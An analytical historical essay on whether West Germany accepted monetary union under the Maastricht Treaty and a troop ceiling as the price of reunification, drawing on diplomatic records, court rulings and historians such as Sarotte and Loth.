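German officials had long feared an "inflation union". A government that borrows too much in a shared currency may press the central bank to buy its debt, or press other governments to pay it. The treaty was meant to prevent both. Article 104 forbids the ECB and the national central banks to lend to governments or to buy debt "directly from them", but does not cover purchases from other investors. Under Article 104b, the no-bailout clause, neither the Community nor other member states are liable for a government's debts. The Bank of England considered this clause necessary for markets to discipline governments, since lenders who expected a rescue would have less reason to charge a reckless government higher interest. The treaty does allow financial assistance to a state in severe difficulties caused by exceptional events beyond its control, but the ministers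 must agree unanimously unless the cause is a natural disaster.

Article 104c requires governments to avoid "excessive government deficits". If a deficit or debt exceeds the treaty's reference value, the European Commission reports on it, and the finance ministers decide whether the deficit is excessive. If they decide it is, they make private recommendations to the government, which they can publish if it takes no effective action. If it still does not comply, they can set a deadline, and after that demand an interest-free deposit or impose fines. Each step from the recommendations onwards needs two thirds of the weighted votes, excluding those of the government concerned. The article also rules out the usual way of enforcing Community law, which is for the Commission or another state to take the government to the European Court of Justice. Enforcement therefore depends on ministers whose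 own governments may later need leniency. Sarotte (2010), in *Eurozone Crisis as Historical Legacy*, writes of the penalties in general that governments did not want them to be too strict in case they got into difficulties themselves.

### Three stages and a deadline

The plan had three stages. In the first, from July 1990, governments and central banks were to cooperate more closely. In the second, from 1 January 1994, a European Monetary Institute would prepare the new system while national authorities kept control of interest rates. In the third, the participating governments would lock their exchange rates irrevocably and the ECB would take over, with common notes and coins to follow. To enter the third stage, a country had to make its central bank independent and meet the treaty's convergence criteria.

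| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Inflation | No more than 1.5 percentage points above that of, at most, the three countries with the most stable prices |
| Long-term interest rate | No more than 2 percentage points above the rate in those countries |
| Government deficit | No more than 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) |
| Government debt | No more than 60 per cent of GDP |
| Exchange rate | At least two years within the normal bands of the European Monetary System, without devaluing |

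The budget limits allowed exceptions. A deficit above 3 per cent could pass if it had fallen substantially and come close to the limit, or if the excess was small, exceptional and temporary. Debt above 60 per cent could pass if it was "sufficiently diminishing".

Article 109j, which CVCE's *Article from the Treaty on European Union relating to the convergence criteria* (2012) reproduces, set the timetable for the third stage of monetary union. By the end of 1996 the heads of government were to decide whether most member states met the conditions and whether to begin the stage. If they had set no date by the end of 1997, it "shall start on 1 January 1999" with whichever countries qualified. The heads of government would choose those countries by a qualified majority of 54 of the 76 weighted votes, cast by at least eight governments. Germany, with ten votes, could not stop monetary union from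 starting under the treaty, nor could it keep a country out without allies.

### German and French demands

| Demand | Main advocate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent central bank committed to stable prices | Germany | Accepted |
| Measurable conditions for entry | Germany | Accepted, with room for judgement |
| No liability for other states' debts; fines for excessive deficits | Germany | Accepted |
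| Fixed date for the common currency | France | Accepted, 1999 at the latest |
| European central bank from the start of the second stage | France | Refused; a preparatory institute instead |
| "Economic government" with binding guidelines | France | Reduced to recommendations |
| Fund to help weaker states meet the criteria | Spain | A narrower fund for environmental and transport projects |
| Stronger European Parliament | Germany | Partly accepted |

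Germany also limited ministers' influence over the exchange rate. They could choose a formal exchange-rate system with outside currencies after consulting the ECB. Otherwise, they could give the bank only "general orientations", which were not to interfere with price stability.

Germany's main concession was to accept a fixed date for monetary union. Loth reports that Theo Waigel, the finance minister, and his state secretary, Horst Köhler, did not want to set one. They wanted countries to achieve stable prices and sound budgets first, however long that took. Kohl gave way in steps. In October 1990 he agreed to begin the second stage in 1994, but only if the economies had converged sufficiently. Mitterrand and Delors had wanted it to begin a year earlier. For some time Kohl refused to set a date for the third stage. At Maastricht the Italian prime minister, Giulio Andreotti, proposed 1 January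 1999 as the latest date, and Kohl accepted, which took Waigel and Köhler completely by surprise. Loth concludes that Kohl cared more about making the decision irreversible than about fully guaranteeing stability.

Sarotte describes the bargain as a currency union largely on German terms, with a German compromise on timing. This is accurate for the individual clauses but understates France's gain. One of France's main aims was to end what Loth calls the "hegemonic position" of the Bundesbank, and monetary union would do that regardless of the new bank's statute. The date mattered to France for the same reason. Without it, a German government could have kept delaying the union by judging that the other economies were not ready.

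### The political union

Kohl also wanted a political union, which the governments negotiated in a parallel conference from December 1990. For him it meant above all a more democratic Community. In a joint letter that month, he and Mitterrand proposed that the European Parliament share in making laws and approve the president of the Commission, and that ministers normally decide by majority. Kohl thought German voters would accept the loss of the mark only if they saw progress on political union.

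Kohl got much less than he wanted. The European Parliament gained an equal say over laws in some areas and the right to confirm a new Commission. National governments kept control of foreign policy and home affairs, and the treaty mentioned a common defence only as a later possibility. Kohl did secure agreement to hold a conference in 1996 to review the treaty.

Sarotte attributes the outcome to Mitterrand, who was willing to discuss joint economic management but did not want new political institutions. In her words, "Europe would share a currency but not a treasury." Loth gives Germany a larger part in the failure. In September 1991 the Dutch government proposed a draft that gave the Parliament more power and brought foreign policy and home affairs under Community law. It was closer to Kohl's stated aims than the rival draft from Luxembourg, but it played down the common foreign and defence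 policy that Kohl and Mitterrand were promoting together. Germany supported the Luxembourg draft under French pressure.

Loth also traces the weakness of joint economic policy mainly to the Bundesbank. The French finance minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, wanted an economic government for the Community, but the Bundesbank feared that it would interfere with monetary policy, and Germany resisted it. The two accounts are compatible because France resisted a different institution, the parliamentary union that Kohl wanted.

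Kohl sought a stronger European Parliament, which would not have given Europe a common treasury, so it is only partly true that Germany sought a political union to match the currency and failed to get it. The Bundesbank's president, Helmut Schlesinger, came closer to asking for a common treasury. In 1993 he told Germany's constitutional court that monetary union could ultimately succeed only as part of a political union responsible for all the essential tasks of public finance, a union that no government had proposed at Maastricht.

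### Leaving the monetary union

The governments concluded the treaty for an unlimited period and included no procedure for leaving. On 1 December 1991 the finance ministers rejected a Dutch proposal to let any state drop out once the heads of government had decided to begin the third stage. Only Britain and Denmark obtained protocols exempting them, so Germany had no such right. EUR-Lex's *Protocol on certain provisions relating to the United Kingdom* (1992) states that Britain need not enter the third stage "without a separate decision to do so by its government and Parliament". Denmark, whose constitution might require a referendum, reserved a similar right.

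The practical obstacles would be greater than the legal ones. To leave the monetary union after 1999, Germany would have to issue a new currency and decide which debts and bank deposits to convert into it. Investors who expected the new mark to be strong would move money into German banks as soon as they heard of the plan. In 2010, Sarotte expected that a new mark would rise enough to damage German exports and jobs.

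### The Constitutional Court's judgment

The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, approved the treaty on 2 December 1992 with 543 of the 568 votes cast. It also passed a resolution to give itself some of the control that Germany had not obtained in the treaty. In the resolution, the Bundestag called for a strict interpretation of the convergence criteria and said the government would need its consent before voting to begin the third stage. Waigel confirmed in April 1993 that the government would seek parliament's backing.

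Ratification then had to wait for the constitutional court. Manfred Brunner, a former chairman of the liberal party in Bavaria, and four Green members of the European Parliament had asked the court to block the treaty. The Independent reported that Germany was behind even Britain in completing ratification by the time the court ruled.

In its judgment of 12 October 1993 (*BVerfGE 89, 155*), the Bundesverfassungsgericht dismissed the complaints and allowed Germany to ratify the treaty. On several points, the court's interpretation of the treaty left Germany more freedom than the text suggests.

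Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated 1 January 1999, the treaty's date for starting the final stage of monetary union, as a target rather than an enforceable date. It held that the member states had to make a serious effort to meet the date, but that in Community practice such dates served to speed up integration, as a senior Commission official had confirmed at the hearing. This reading is hard to reconcile with the treaty's wording, which says the final stage "shall start" on that date.

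The court also held that the other governments could not soften the convergence criteria without German consent. A protocol to the treaty required unanimity to change the details of the criteria, so a majority could not ignore them when choosing the members. Majority voting could settle only disagreements about estimates, assessments and forecasts. This still left the majority considerable discretion, because deciding whether a debt is falling fast enough is an assessment.

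The judges called Germany one of the "masters of the treaties" and said it could ultimately revoke its membership by a contrary act. They reasoned that the German parliament had agreed to a monetary union committed to stable prices, so if the union failed to keep prices stable, the treaty would not prevent Germany from leaving as a last resort. Acts by European institutions that went beyond the powers parliament had approved would have no force in Germany.

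The court declined to make political union a condition. It noted that in the nineteenth century Germany had unified its currency only after unifying politically. But in its view, whether to have a common currency without political union was a political decision for which the government and parliament had to answer.

Reactions to the judgment differed from the first day. According to The Independent, one man in the courtroom declared that "monetary union is dead", while Waigel said the judges had imposed "no chains" and had only repeated the government's own conditions. *Constitutional Reservations against Maastricht Dismissed* (1993), a cabinet briefing by the German Foreign Office and Federal Ministry of Finance, welcomed the ruling. It told ministers that entry into the third stage was not automatic and that convergence took priority over deadlines.

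These reservations mattered mainly before entry. The court admitted that parliament would have almost no influence over the ECB's decisions, and justified this by arguing that an independent bank protects the value of money better than politicians who need short-term support. After entry, Germany's main safeguard was the right to leave. This right rested on German constitutional law, which did not bind the other member states, and it did not reduce the cost of leaving.

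The safeguards at entry proved weaker than the Bundestag had promised in its resolution. In March 1998 the Commission recommended eleven countries for membership. The Bundesbank had serious concerns about the public finances of Belgium and Italy but called a start in 1999 defensible. Several professors asked the Federal Constitutional Court to make the government seek a postponement or insist on strict criteria. The court unanimously dismissed their complaints in its *Order of the Second Senate of 31 March 1998* (1998). It said the treaty left room for economic and political judgement, which was the responsibility of the government and parliament. Citizens who feared for the value of their money could not have that judgement reviewed through a constitutional complaint.

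### How monetary union differs from the troop ceiling

Germany accepted a troop ceiling on armed forces that it would still control, but in agreeing to monetary union it promised to hand over control of its monetary policy. The Maastricht Treaty's deficit limit is closer to the troop ceiling, because each government still controls its own budget.

| | Troop ceiling | Monetary union | Deficit limit |
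|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Armed forces | Interest rates and currency | National budget |
| Who controls it | German government | European Central Bank | German government |
| What Germany would have to do to break the promise | Recruit more soldiers | Create a new currency | Borrow more |
| Penalty in the treaty | None | None for leaving | Fines, if the other governments vote for them |

The troop ceiling lasts only as long as each new German government chooses to respect it. A government that wanted 400,000 soldiers would need money and recruits, but it would already have the barracks, the officers and the authority to give the orders. The deficit limit has the same weakness despite its fines, and Germany later exceeded it. A chancellor cannot disregard an ECB interest-rate decision in this way, because it takes effect in Germany without the chancellor's cooperation. Monetary union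 is therefore a better answer to the commitment problem, since France did not have to guess what a German government would want in 2010 if that government would have no national interest rate to set.

Germany kept the Bundesbank and its staff to carry out the common monetary policy on the ECB's instructions, so a government determined to restore the mark would have an institution to start from. The Bundesbank also continued to set German interest rates until the end of 1998, and other countries largely had to follow them. Until then, the promise to give up the mark depended on German goodwill as much as the troop ceiling did. Germany's neighbours had less leverage in those years because the Four Powers' rights had ended in March 1991 and the last Russian troops were due to leave by the end of 1994. If Germany had refused to go ahead in 1998, France could have invoked the treaty and penalized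 Germany politically, but it could no longer have delayed reunification.

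## The case that the constraints were a price

On the view that the constraints were a price, Germany accepted them because other governments made them a condition of reunification. In the winter of 1989, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States could all still delay reunification, though France had lost that power by 1998.

The argument is that other governments could delay or spoil reunification, that they told the West German government in Bonn what they wanted in return for their cooperation, that Bonn met their terms, and that it would not have done so at that time without the pressure. The last claim is the hardest to prove because it is counterfactual. The timing matters because Kohl had supported monetary union in principle before the Berlin Wall opened, and the end of the Cold War would probably have shrunk the Bundeswehr anyway. Both points are consistent with the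 argument, which requires only that pressure changed what Germany agreed to or when it agreed.

Most of the evidence comes from negotiations with France, which wanted a date for the conference on monetary union, and with the Soviet Union, which wanted money, a much smaller German army, and a less threatening NATO.

### Kohl's reasons for putting off a date

The Delors committee's plan of April 1989 for a common currency treated an intergovernmental conference as the critical step from which everything else would follow, but, as Sarotte points out, its deadlines were vague enough to put the whole plan at risk. Earlier plans had stalled, including one from 1970 that promised monetary union within ten years. Karl Otto Pöhl, then president of the Bundesbank, expected this one to take "at least 100 years."

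Pöhl's recollection appears in *The Price of Unity* (Sauga, Simons and Wiegrefe, 2010), a Der Spiegel article that draws on formerly secret German Foreign Ministry files. France held the Community's presidency in the second half of 1989, and Mitterrand's staff called Kohl's office with growing urgency. They wanted the Strasbourg summit of 8–9 December to set a date in 1990 for the conference.

Kohl faced an election at the end of 1990. The Bundesbank, the finance ministry and much of the CSU, his party's Bavarian ally, opposed giving up the mark. The far-right Republicans were gaining seats with anti-European slogans. Kohl told President Bush that the mark was "part of our national pride", and in the summer of 1989 he told Mitterrand that German public opinion was not yet ready to lose it.

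Kohl later repeated in a letter that monetary union should go together with political union. He therefore proposed more rights for the European Parliament and a second conference on institutional reform, with both conferences to finish in 1992. Mitterrand's advisers suspected that he was playing for time. They may have been right, but the proposal was more than a delaying tactic, because Kohl kept pressing for a stronger European Parliament long after he had conceded the date. Sauga and colleagues date the letter only to some weeks after the summer conversation, so it is unclear how much Kohl knew about events in East Germany when he wrote it.

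Either way, Kohl was in no hurry. Sarotte writes that he agreed with the aim of a common currency but had suggested it was a task for future decades. His reluctance matters for the fourth step of the argument because within a few weeks he accepted the date France wanted.

### From the Ten-Point Plan to Strasbourg

On 28 November 1989, nineteen days after the Wall opened, Kohl presented his Ten-Point Plan without consulting his Western allies. It proposed a confederation of the two German states as a route to unity. According to his advisers, Mitterrand raged about it for several hours. Genscher hurried to Paris to explain.

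In a 45-minute meeting, Mitterrand told Genscher that Germany could hope for reunification only within a strong Community, and that Germany was "dragging its heels" on monetary union. If Germany absorbed the East and then became overbearing, he said, its partners would become less like friends and would follow "their own reflexes". He said Germany therefore faced a "very important choice" at Strasbourg. The German ambassador, Franz Pfeffer, took the minutes and thought the conversation so significant that he recorded even Mitterrand's repetitions. In the same period, Mitterrand warned the German government that it could end up as isolated as in 1913, when France, Britain and Russia had stood together against it.

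Genscher replied that the Strasbourg summit should decide to hold the conference. The two governments then exchanged letters and draft wordings for several days. Bonn agreed that the conference would open at the end of 1990, and it reduced its demands for political union. Kohl's office told the French government "It is OK" two days before the summit.

Pfeffer's minutes are the best evidence that France made its support for reunification conditional. A German diplomat wrote them at the time, before anyone was arguing about whether Germany had sacrificed the mark for unity, and they record both the demand and Genscher's answer in the same conversation. Sauga and colleagues write that Mitterrand was threatening to veto reunification, but the words they quote mention isolation and partners who would look after themselves, not a veto. That may have been enough of a threat to a government that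 needed French cooperation at every stage.

Kohl met with hostility at the summit. One leader after another rejected his appeal for faster progress towards unity, and they attached many conditions to the approval they finally gave. They accepted the French timetable for the conference in principle and did not discuss political union. That same month Kohl told Baker, the American secretary of state, that he had made this decision against German interests.

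Sarotte describes a bargain from which both sides gained. Mitterrand asked for a conference by the end of 1990 and for an announcement while France still held the presidency. In return he would argue for German unity within the Community, and he accepted an independent European central bank. The public result was the paired decisions at Strasbourg on the conference and on German unity. Sarotte quotes David Marsh, a historian of the euro, who calls the understanding between Kohl and Mitterrand "the essential deal" that put Europe on the path to Maastricht.

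The conference opened on 15 December 1990, thirteen days after the German election, which spared Kohl from campaigning while his ministers negotiated the end of the mark. In early January 1990, he was still unsure of Mitterrand's support when the two met at Latché, Mitterrand's country house. Joachim Bitterlich, who handled relations with Paris in Kohl's office, says Mitterrand stopped opposing reunification after that meeting. If Bitterlich is right, French opposition ended about a month after France had secured the date for the conference.

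### What the participants said later

Twenty years later the participants still disagreed, mostly along national lines, about whether there had been a deal. Hubert Védrine, Mitterrand's adviser, is convinced that Mitterrand would not have agreed to a larger Germany without German concessions on the currency. Védrine says Mitterrand wanted the Community to draw closer together as Germany united, and could negotiate progress only on money. This plausibly explains why France asked for monetary union in particular. By 1989 the Delors committee had already prepared a plan for it, whereas any other large step would have had to start from nothing.

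On the German side, Wolfgang Schäuble, who negotiated the Unification Treaty with East Germany, insists that "no such trade-off ever occurred" and that monetary union played at most a minor part in the decisions on unity. Bitterlich also denies a deal and thinks monetary union would have come without reunification. Waigel, the finance minister, argues that Europe introduced the euro exactly on the planned timetable.

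Waigel's argument does not settle much. The first stage of monetary union did begin on 1 July 1990 as planned, but the dispute in late 1989 was over a conference for which the Delors committee had set no date, so the timetable could not have determined when Kohl agreed to it. Waigel also allowed that monetary union may have eased some of the Allies' fears. Bitterlich's claim is harder to answer, but it is about whether monetary union would have happened. Even if he is right, monetary union could still have been a price of reunification if reunification determined its timing.

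Both groups had reasons to remember events as they did. Védrine credits Mitterrand with a great diplomatic success, while the German ministers had to defend reunification and the euro against the charge that foreigners had extorted the mark from Germany. Two witnesses are more persuasive because they depart from their own side's usual account. Bernd Pfaffenbach, a senior official in Kohl's office, recalls that Bonn had always insisted on political union before monetary union and "sacrificed that position" in the negotiations. Pöhl thinks monetary union might not have come about without reunification. But he was hostile to Kohl, and told the Financial Times while both men were in office that Kohl knew nothing about economics.

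Genscher, who had given Mitterrand his answer, wrote in his memoirs that signing the Maastricht Treaty fulfilled his promises during reunification that a united Germany would keep working for European integration. He therefore connected the two events himself, contrary to Schäuble's claim. But his words do not show that he made those promises in exchange for reunification, because a promise can be either part of a bargain or a freely offered reassurance.

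### What Moscow stood to lose

The Soviet Union could withhold more than France could. The settlement needed both countries' signatures, and the Soviet Union also had an army in East Germany. But its position was getting worse. In February and March 1990 it signed agreements to withdraw its forces from Czechoslovakia and Hungary. In April, American intelligence analysts judged the Warsaw Pact "essentially dead" as a military alliance.

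Reunification would add to these losses. East Germany was Moscow's most important military ally, as Geiger, Lillteicher and Wentker (2021) explain in *Zwei plus Vier*, a collection of essays on the settlement. Moscow would lose that ally's army, while the Bundeswehr, which ranked as NATO's second-strongest conventional army, would grow stronger. The whole of Germany might also end up in NATO. A limit on German troops was therefore an obvious Soviet demand, and the West German government expected it.

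The two sides first argued about where to discuss the limit. Soviet negotiators wanted to settle it in the Two-plus-Four talks. Bonn and its allies thought that would look like the Treaty of Versailles, in which the victors of the First World War had dictated the size of the German army. They preferred the arms-control negotiations in Vienna, where other countries could accept limits too. But the delegates in Vienna were negotiating about weapons and had put off discussing troop numbers. In May 1990 officials in the West German Foreign Ministry drafted a plan to limit troop numbers in all the states. The American government held it back because it feared another dispute about how many soldiers each side actually had, which East and West had failed to settle in sixteen years of earlier talks.

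### From 250,000 to 370,000

On 23 May 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Genscher in Geneva that the united Germany should cut its forces to between 200,000 and 250,000 within three years. Genscher was willing to make cuts, but only in proportion to those of other countries. The defence ministry in Bonn thought even the reductions the Foreign Ministry had in mind went too far.

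| Proposal or agreement | Limit on German forces | Cut from the roughly 550,000 then serving in both armies |
|---|---|---|
| Shevardnadze, May 1990 | 200,000–250,000 | 55–64% |
| Genscher's opening offer for the July talks | 350,000 | 36% |
| Kohl and Gorbachev, 16 July 1990 | 370,000 | 33% |

In early June, Shevardnadze gave Baker the Soviet terms at a conference in Copenhagen. He said Moscow needed a lower ceiling on the size of the Bundeswehr for its own security. With that ceiling and a more political NATO, it could accept a united Germany as a member of the alliance. Baker passed this on to Genscher. No French official is on record as linking a demand to consent to reunification so plainly.

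Two days later Shevardnadze advised Genscher to present the limit as a "voluntary declaration", and said that otherwise there would be no CFE Treaty. Germany did issue its own declaration, which the Two-plus-Four Treaty merely quotes, but the Soviet government, which was demanding the limit, had suggested calling it voluntary. The form of the promise is therefore weak evidence that Germany made it freely.

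The threat to the CFE Treaty would also have hurt Moscow. The Soviet government wanted a summit of all the European states at the end of 1990, and the Americans had refused to hold it unless the treaty was ready to sign, so Moscow had its own reasons to reach agreement. When Genscher and Shevardnadze met again on 11 June, in Brest on the Soviet side of the Polish border, they discussed the size of the German army at length in private. According to the German account, this was evidently the core problem for the Soviet side.

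Kohl thought Genscher's troop limit of 350,000 was too low, and the two quarreled loudly about it on the flight to Moscow in July. Kohl got 370,000, which was 120,000 above the top of the Soviet range. This suggests that he saw the troop cuts as a sacrifice and bargained to limit them. A government that only wanted to look harmless would have had less reason to argue over the last 20,000 soldiers. However, the difference between the two men was small, and both had already accepted a large cut.

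### The July talks

On 15 July 1990 Kohl and Gorbachev met in Moscow with only two advisers. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has translated the Soviet record of the meeting as *From the One-on-One Conversation of M.S. Gorbachev with H. Kohl*. In it, Kohl says they must overcome "three barriers" for Germany to gain full sovereignty: the Soviet troops in Germany, German membership of NATO, and the size of the future German army.

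Kohl wanted the Four Powers' rights to end as soon as Germany united. Gorbachev called this "not entirely realistic", because the six states would need time to ratify a treaty. He said they could agree in principle to abolish the rights, but only with an agreement allowing Soviet troops to remain for three or four years. He did not want the troops to lack a legal basis and look like occupiers. Kohl accepted the period at once and asked for a new agreement, because Germans would associate the old East German treaties with occupation.

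Gorbachev accepted that a united Germany would legally be a member of NATO, but he wanted the alliance to stay out of the former East Germany while Soviet troops were there. He also spoke of beginning negotiations on their withdrawal only after the transition period. Had he insisted on this, the troops might have stayed much longer than the final treaty allowed. Kohl repeated that eastern Germany would join NATO's area once the Soviet troops had gone, and the treaty provided for this.

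Gorbachev and Kohl did not bargain over nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Gorbachev said he assumed Germany would forgo them, and Kohl answered that there could be no doubt about it. West Germany had already renounced most of them, and nothing in Kohl's reply suggests that he was giving anything up. If the renunciation was one of the concessions Germany made in exchange for reunification, Germany was ready to make it before anyone asked.

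The next day, in the Caucasus, Kohl and Gorbachev agreed on a figure of 370,000 German troops and on a German declaration to that effect, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, which cite Nikolaus Meyer-Landrut's 1992 study of the CFE Treaty. Bonn kept its allies closely informed, but the deal was between the West German and Soviet governments. When Kohl announced it on 17 July, in a statement reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, he said he assumed that the three Western powers and East Germany would support it.

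Kohl announced that the united Germany would have 45 per cent fewer troops than the combined authorised strength of the two armies. This implies an authorised total of about 670,000, far more than were serving. The percentage therefore overstated the real cut, which gave Gorbachev a larger figure to show his generals.

### What Moscow received in money and assurances

Germany also paid for the Soviet departure. At the July meeting, Kohl reminded Gorbachev that Bonn had kept its word on credits. He then asked what would happen to the returning soldiers and offered to help train them for civilian jobs. "Plus housing", Gorbachev added. Kohl agreed on condition that they call it housing for Soviet citizens, because he did not want Germany to appear to be aiding the Soviet army.

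A diplomatic report on the July agreement, published by the Swiss document collection Dodis, lists the advantages Gorbachev had secured. Germany would pay the "substantial" costs of the Soviet withdrawal, keep seeking Western aid for the Soviet Union, and sign a comprehensive treaty with it. The report weighs these gains and the troop limit against the withdrawal and the end of Moscow's demand for a neutral Germany. *Results of the Kohl-Gorbachev Talks*, published by German History in Documents and Images, similarly describes the outcome as NATO membership in exchange for disarmament and economic aid.

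Gorbachev told Kohl that some Soviet officers and journalists were accusing him of "selling our Victory for deutschemarks". He rejected the charge as too simple but did not deny that money was part of the arrangement, and within minutes he asked for housing.

The other part of what the Soviet Union received in return for its consent came from NATO, which made a series of conciliatory moves in the ten weeks before the July talks. Geiger and colleagues regard these moves as important in winning that consent.

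| Date (1990) | NATO or American step |
|---|---|
| 3 May | Bush gives up plans to modernise short-range nuclear missiles based on land. |
| 22–23 May | NATO defence ministers suspend the target of 3 per cent for national defence budgets. |
| 8 June | NATO foreign ministers offer the Warsaw Pact states "friendship and cooperation". |
| 5–6 July | At a summit in London, NATO leaders promise to review the strategy that allowed first use of nuclear weapons, to reduce their forces and not to attack first, and they invite Gorbachev to Brussels. |

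Gorbachev told Kohl that the London summit had been "a big step" and that it mattered for future plans that the West no longer saw the Soviet Union as an enemy. France and Britain also announced large cuts to their forces in Germany, so the Soviet Union would not be the only victor of 1945 to withdraw troops. On 24 July Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, wrote to Kohl that Britain would halve its Army of the Rhine by 1995.

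Moscow got less protection from what Western leaders told it in private than from what it got in writing. On 9 February 1990 Baker assured Gorbachev that NATO would move "not one inch eastward". *NATO Expansion* (National Security Archive, 2017) places this remark among many assurances about Soviet security that Western leaders gave during the negotiations on Germany and into 1991. The Two-plus-Four Treaty contains no such general promise and restricts foreign troops and nuclear weapons only in the former East Germany. By contrast, Moscow made sure that the German troop limit appeared in the treaty, even if only as a quotation.

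### Thatcher's objections and Poland's border

Thatcher disliked the prospect of a larger Germany at least as much as Mitterrand did, and said so more openly. At a special summit in November 1989 she declared that borders were not on the agenda, and at Strasbourg she attacked Kohl. Britain had the same legal rights over Germany as France did. Yet Germany gave her nothing comparable to the date for the conference.

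The difference lay mainly in what the two leaders wanted. Mitterrand asked for something Kohl could give while still pursuing reunification. Thatcher wanted to slow reunification down, and she did not want the monetary union France sought. A veto is useful in bargaining only if its holder is willing to give it up in return for something. By September 1990 her foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, was telling the other ministers in Moscow that Germany's division had been dangerous for all of Europe and that everyone could be happy for the Germans.

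Other governments had misgivings about reunification but no formal say in it. In 1984 Giulio Andreotti, then Italy's foreign minister, said that there were two German states and that there should remain two. He was prime minister when Germany reunited, but Italy had no Four Power rights to give up in exchange for German concessions.

Poland had no vote either, but it got the guarantee it wanted, which was final recognition of its western border on the Oder and Neisse rivers. West Germany had accepted the border in a 1970 treaty, but only until a peace settlement for the whole of Germany, so Poles had reason to worry as that settlement approached. Until the summer of 1990 they regarded the Soviet troops in their country as a safeguard against German claims.

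Poland succeeded because the Four Powers took up its demand. In June the two German parliaments passed identical resolutions accepting the border. The Polish foreign minister later joined the six ministers for talks in Paris, where they agreed on how to settle it. *September 12 Two-plus Four Ministerial in Moscow*, the National Security Archive's American account of the signing session, records Hurd saying that the six were "honoring their commitment to the Poles". At the same meeting Genscher promised a binding border treaty as soon as possible after unification, and Germany signed one in November. Here others set a condition and Germany met it, although the Polish government could not have delayed reunification on its own. On 6 September, with the border question settled, Poland decided to ask Moscow to remove its troops.

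France's foreign minister, Roland Dumas, asked for a statement in the minutes welcoming the fact that the settlement was a treaty, as France had wished "from the beginning", so that international law would always apply to it. French leaders evidently did not want Germany's commitments to depend on German goodwill alone.

### Could France have stopped reunification?

The main objection to seeing the constraints as a price is that France and Britain had very little to offer in return. By 4 December 1989, four days before the Strasbourg summit, Bush had publicly backed German unity. The East German state was losing its authority, and it soon became clear that most East Germans wanted to join the Federal Republic. To block unification, Mitterrand would have had to oppose the United States, West Germany and a freely elected East German parliament. He would also have damaged the partnership with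 Bonn on which French policy in Europe depended. If Kohl understood this, he had no reason to make concessions for French consent, and his agreement at Strasbourg needs another explanation.

France's later experience supports the objection. Dumas, supported by Mitterrand, suggested an earlier date for the conference because German unification was speeding up, according to the title of a British embassy report catalogued by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (*UKE Paris telegram 340 to FCO*). The conference opened in the last month that the Strasbourg decision allowed. So if France tried to demand more from Germany as unification sped up, it failed.

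Defenders of the view that the constraints were a price can reply that Kohl had to decide in early December, when the outcome was still uncertain. Gorbachev did not accept the Germans' right to unite until February, and East Germans did not vote until March. In his own plan, Kohl spoke of a confederation and set no date for unity. Mitterrand, Thatcher and Gorbachev might still have worked together to slow him down. He could not be sure that American support would overcome opposition from all three, and even a delay would have been harmful while East Germans were leaving in large numbers.

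French opposition could have hurt Kohl politically even without a credible threat of a veto. Sarotte argues that West German voters, most of whom favoured European integration and worried about the cost of rebuilding the East, would have resisted a reunification that alienated the European Community. Because France was influential in the Community, Kohl needed Mitterrand's approval for domestic as well as diplomatic reasons. On this view, the warning about isolation was effective even if Mitterrand would never have refused to sign a settlement.

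The modest size of the French demand also supports this reply. At Strasbourg Kohl agreed to open a negotiation, and Germany could still have rejected its result, since any change to the Community's treaties needed every member's consent. Limited leverage could have been enough to obtain a date for the negotiation. But this defence explains why Kohl agreed to a conference in 1990 much better than it explains why he accepted an irreversible currency union in December 1991, when the Four Powers' rights had already ended. To explain that decision too, supporters of the price reading have to argue that the negotiation had become too hard to abandon or that Kohl and Genscher felt bound by their promises.

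The objection is much weaker in the Soviet case. Neither American support nor an East German election could remove the Soviet army from East Germany. The Americans also did not try to shield Germany from the Soviet demand for a smaller German army. Baker reported the demand to Genscher and, in September, signed the treaty that limited the army's size.

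## The case that Germany chose them

Moscow demanded a smaller German army and Paris demanded a date for the conference, but the West German government may have already intended to do both. On the reassurance reading, the leaders in Bonn thought their neighbours had good reason to worry about a larger Germany, and chose to bind the country so that it would not threaten them. People who hold this view accept that Mitterrand and Shevardnadze applied pressure, but think Kohl and Genscher would have agreed to much the same constraints without it. The obvious way to test this is to look at what Kohl and Genscher did before 9 November 1989, when nobody could yet trade consent to German unity for anything.

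### Monetary union before the Wall opened

Mitterrand took up the idea of a common currency in the mid-1980s. In June 1984 his confidant Roland Dumas proposed turning the Community's unit of account into a real currency, mainly so that Europe would depend less on the dollar. Wilfried Loth, in *Vierteljahrshefte für Zeitgeschichte* (2013), writes that Kohl took monetary union for granted as part of a united Europe but would not move without support at home. Kohl's finance minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, worked closely with the Bundesbank and was popular enough to be a potential rival. Pöhl, the Bundesbank's president, did not oppose monetary union outright but insisted that governments agree on its complete design before taking any step. Loth thinks he deliberately set a condition that would be hard to meet.

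The deadlock began to ease in the winter of 1986–87. The dollar fell sharply and the franc came under pressure against the mark. Jacques Chirac, the French prime minister, blamed the Bundesbank for raising interest rates. Stoltenberg defended the bank in public but had to admit within the government that its critics were right. In January 1987 the finance ministers raised the value of the mark by 3 per cent, and France avoided a devaluation. Genscher concluded that the European Monetary System would not last long if it kept working so unevenly.

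Genscher also had a political reason. Gorbachev's reforms were bringing East and West closer together, and Genscher expected France to watch whether the West Germans stayed committed to the Community or went their own way. According to the account of his thinking that Loth quotes, this question would become more pressing once German unification was under discussion, and by then Bonn's position had to be unambiguous. If Genscher reasoned this way in 1988, he wanted to tie Germany down before unification came up, as the reassurance reading requires. However, the account is retrospective, and his own paper from the time does not contain this argument.

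In *Memorandum for the creation of a European monetary area*, dated 26 February 1988, Genscher (1988) called a common currency area with a European central bank "an economically necessary supplement" to the single market. He argued that it would make Europe less dependent on the dollar and push governments towards similar economic policies. The bank was to be independent, give priority to stable money and never have to finance government deficits. He asked the Community's June summit in Hanover to appoint five to seven independent experts to draft the bank's statute within a year, using the Bundesbank's law as a guide. He did not mention anyone's fear of Germany, but this reveals little about his motives, because he was writing for German sceptics, who were unlikely to support giving up the mark to reassure the French.

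Genscher's memorandum adopted the Bundesbank's own conditions, so opponents could object only to the procedure. He published it as a personal statement, without clearing it with the cabinet, and Loth thinks he meant to pressure the chancellor, who was still hesitating, into a decision. The memorandum is good evidence of Genscher's aims but not of the government's.

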